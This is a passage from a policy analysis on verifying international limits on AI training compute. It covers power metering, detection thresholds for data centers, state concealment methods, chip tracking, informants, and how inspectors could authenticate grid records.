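Energy use is difficult to convert into a count of operations because a chip's efficiency depends on the work it is doing, its clock speed and its temperature. A simpler option is to count the hours in which chips were active, using a meter on the power supply to each server. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs should have taken 6 million, the company must account for the other 1.2 million. On H100s at 40% utilization, those hours are enough for about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Inspectors would have to assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently, because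 otherwise a company could hide a secret run by claiming that its other work was slow.

More detailed measurement reduces error but needs more equipment. A few standard meters can measure the power use of a whole data center, including its cooling, while measuring each chip precisely may require changing the server's design.

Confirming a shutdown is much easier. If a 100 MW site draws only 2 MW, it can't be running more than about 1,500 H100s, whatever their workload. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors would also need to know about any on-site generators.

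### How small a site can be and still stand out

To find undeclared sites, inspectors have to distinguish them from other electricity customers. *How to Catch a GPU* examines how this becomes harder as sites get smaller, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The worldwide data center counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Site | Steady load | Data centers at least this large | Other customers with similar loads | Cooling visible from outside |
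|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Bitcoin mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals and universities | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | 1,325–30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses | Air-cooled chillers |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Mid-size businesses, "millions" in the United States | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

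Pilz and Heim did not estimate the number of data centers above 1 MW, so the middle row gives only limits based on the other two rows. Strictly, its lower limit should be 335. The top row is probably an undercount, because Pilz and Heim lacked data on many Chinese sites and on data centers that companies run for themselves.

The "millions" of similar customers in the bottom row is probably an overestimate. A steady load of 100 kW uses 876 megawatt-hours a year, so two million such customers would use about 1,750 TWh, more than all commercial customers in the United States. The real number must be well below two million, but even a few hundred thousand would be far too many to inspect. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still wrongly flag several hundred.

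A satellite image may identify a 10 MW AI data center, though the power reading alone does not. The cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of large towers beside it would look odd. A 1 MW site needs only chillers like those on a hospital or hotel. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter container with the kind of air conditioner found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

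The evidence for a limit of about 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's (2025) satellite-image classifier. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier was not tested in that range. Four misses are also too few to establish that small sites are undetectable, because a classifier that detects half of small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

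*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. It does not report how many sites above 10 MW were in the test, so the perfect score for those sites is also hard to interpret.

The conversion to chips is also approximate. If 10 MW is the power of the whole facility, it supports only 5,000 to 6,000 H100s under the assumptions used earlier for the 10^26 run, or 8,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents with hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2. The physical argument about cooling is more convincing than the exact threshold.

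### Limits far below what a meter can reveal

Many proposed limits apply to much smaller clusters. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposed an agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the agreement. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, set limits in operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* collects these numbers, and the table converts them to H100s, assuming they refer to 16-bit arithmetic.

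| Limit | Approximate size | Server power |
|---|---|---|
| Registration above 16 H100s (MIRI) | 16 H100s | 0.02 MW |
| License above 10^17 operations per second (*A Narrow Path*) | 100 H100s | 0.13 MW |
| License above 10^18 (*Keep the Future Human*) | 1,000 H100s | 1.3 MW |
| Ban above 10^19 (*A Narrow Path*) | 10,000 H100s | 13 MW |
| Ban above 10^20 (*Keep the Future Human*) | 100,000 H100s | 130 MW |

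Only the two bans apply to sites that satellites could probably find. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers, which together draw about 20 kW, as much as 17 average American homes. A utility could not tell from a load of that size that the customer was an AI developer.

Limits on the total size of a training run vary just as much. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban runs above 10^27 operations, which would need more than 500 MW to finish in 100 days on H100s. *Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs above 10^25 operations, which would need 5 to 6 MW over the same period. The MIRI agreement would ban runs above 10^24 operations, which would need about half a megawatt, and would monitor runs above 10^22. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24.

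Stricter limits are meant to offset the fall in the computation needed for a given AI ability. They also make power monitoring less useful, because each reduction adds many more ordinary electricity customers to the list of suspects. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden capacity will be the first part of enforcement to become impossible.

### Concealment and chip records

The size estimates also assume that nobody is hiding a cluster. A government that generates its own power can keep a cluster out of the utility's records. Scher and Thiergart point out that states already build compact power sources large enough for this, such as naval reactors, which can produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Heavy industry can also mask a computing load. A 10 MW cluster would add only 2% to the consumption of a 500 MW smelter, and ordinary changes in production might cause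 larger swings.

Spreading the training over many sites removes the single large load. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. They argue that a determined state could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%.

*How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. It recommends combining power data with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary might still draw an unusual amount of power. This would help with a large, disguised building, but much less with small sites, whose appearance and power use are both unremarkable.

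Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement should mainly track AI chips. They estimated that more than 80% of data centers' electricity at the time went to work other than AI, so inspecting every large data center would mean visiting many buildings without relevant chips, including some that hold government secrets. Chips are also easier to track from the point of manufacture, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' smallest features.

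If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a registered data center, they would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement, but that would still be a large search. Using Epoch AI's data, *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to owners in China who are not individually named in the data. According to the paper, further work could identify most of the remaining owners but would probably leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips, so chip records would also have large gaps in the first years of an agreement.

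Chip tracking also requires cooperation. Huawei designs its AI chips in China, and foreign inspectors would need Chinese permission to count them at the factory. But they would have few factories to visit, whereas a search based on electricity use covers thousands of customers.

### Staff and inspections

The limit of 16 H100s makes more sense as part of this wider system. Inspectors would not expect to notice a 20 kW load, but the limit would force anyone avoiding registration to divide their chips among many sites. The 100,000 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example would need at least 6,250 sites instead of 20.

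MIRI has since tightened the rule to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier training run and require five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulation that extrapolates published experiments to much larger scales. The stronger, more general argument is that tens of thousands of sites would need technicians, any of whom could report the operation.

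Even a centralized project involves many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. It also suggests that staff at energy suppliers could reveal an undeclared cluster. An engineer at the grid company might know that a building registered as a warehouse has a 60 MW connection, even if published statistics don't show it.

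It is unclear how many employees would report a secret site. A government can choose loyal staff, tell each of them very little and watch their communications. The proposal therefore has employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. It also suggests rewards and asylum for informants. These measures would matter most at a state-owned grid company, where an employee who reported a secret site would be accusing the government that owns the company. AI may also reduce the number of potential informants, since a project may need fewer researchers and engineers, although people would still have to build and maintain the data center.

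MIRI's proposal would also allow challenge inspections, in which the United States or China could demand to visit a suspected site. Electricity data could be most useful here. An unexplained 50 MW load could justify a request for an explanation and then a visit, though it would not prove a violation. A false alarm would mean an unnecessary trip for the inspectors and some inconvenience for the host country, which would be tolerable a few dozen times a year but not thousands of times.

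### Unequal access to American and Chinese records

A Chinese official can download a Virginia air permit, count the generators it lists and read a utility's application for the power line to the same site, without asking permission. The lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Southaven showed that information about American sites can become public even when the company and the national government would prefer it stayed private.

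An American official studying a site in China can use satellite images, local announcements and any totals the authorities choose to publish. The official would need help from a state grid company to get readings from individual customers, and that company answers to the authorities whose compliance is in doubt. *How to Catch a GPU* does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

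The United States starts with less information than China, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. American utilities keep each customer's consumption confidential, so China would need cooperation to get meter readings too. A secret military project would also leave fewer public records than a commercial data center. Equal inspection rights would probably still be worth more to the United States, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return.

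Espionage, which Wasil and colleagues include as a method, would not require permission. But a government that stole grid records might be unwilling to share them, because doing so could reveal how it got them. It could then use the records to guide its own investigation, but not to persuade other members of the agreement.

### Authenticating records from a state-owned grid

State ownership could also help a government prove its compliance. If the Chinese government decided to cooperate, it could order a handful of companies to hand over electricity readings from nearly every large customer in the country. The US government would have to collect such readings from some 3,000 utilities, so China might produce a complete set of data sooner.

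The inspectors would then have to decide whether to trust the company's records, since a government that can order the company to hand them over can also order it to alter them. The company might report a cluster's true consumption but mislabel the customer, as officials in Fuzhou did with their bitcoin mine. It could also understate the consumption or leave the customer out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains how inspectors could authenticate power readings at declared data centers. They would install meters in casings that reveal tampering and read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do with their own instruments. The owner could open a random sample of the meters to check that they were not also being used to spy. Inspectors would look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and compare the readings with the building's cooling equipment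 and heat output.

This procedure works because both sides know which building to watch. Doing the same for every customer on a national grid would be impractical. One simpler check is to compare the electricity entering a substation with the total on its customers' meters, as in the search for stolen power in Tianjin. If a substation delivers 500 MW and the grid company has left out a 60 MW cluster, 12% of the power is unaccounted for, well above normal losses of a few percent. The company could hide the gap by also lowering the figures for the substation and the line that feeds it. Inspectors could make this risky by putting their own meters at randomly chosen substations.

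Another safeguard would stop the grid company from changing records after learning what interested the inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments for computing data. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them. A grid company could give inspectors a commitment to each day's readings and later disclose the records they selected. This would prove that the records had not changed since the company made the commitment, but the original readings could still have been false.

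To test whether the labels were true, inspectors could visit customers at random. Suppose there are 5,000 large, steady loads and the company has falsely labeled 20 training clusters among them. If inspectors visit n of the 5,000, their chance of finding at least one cluster is roughly

1 − (1 − n ÷ 5,000)^20

With 100 visits, the chance of finding at least one false label is 33%, and it takes about 545 visits to reach 90%. If there is only one false label, 545 visits have an 11% chance of finding it. Random visits would therefore deter widespread falsification but would not deter someone from hiding a single site. Inspectors could improve the odds by using satellite images to choose sites where the recorded load does not match the visible cooling equipment. A cluster with its own power plant would not be on the list.

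A government with nothing to hide about AI might still refuse to provide such data, because readings from every large customer would also reveal activity at weapons factories, military bases and intelligence agencies. A refusal would therefore be weak evidence of a violation. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center for sensitive AI files, which both countries would build and guard together. Such a center might help here by analyzing the grid records and releasing only a list of suspicious sites. But the host government would have to trust the program that chose those sites, and some of them might be the military facilities it wanted to protect.
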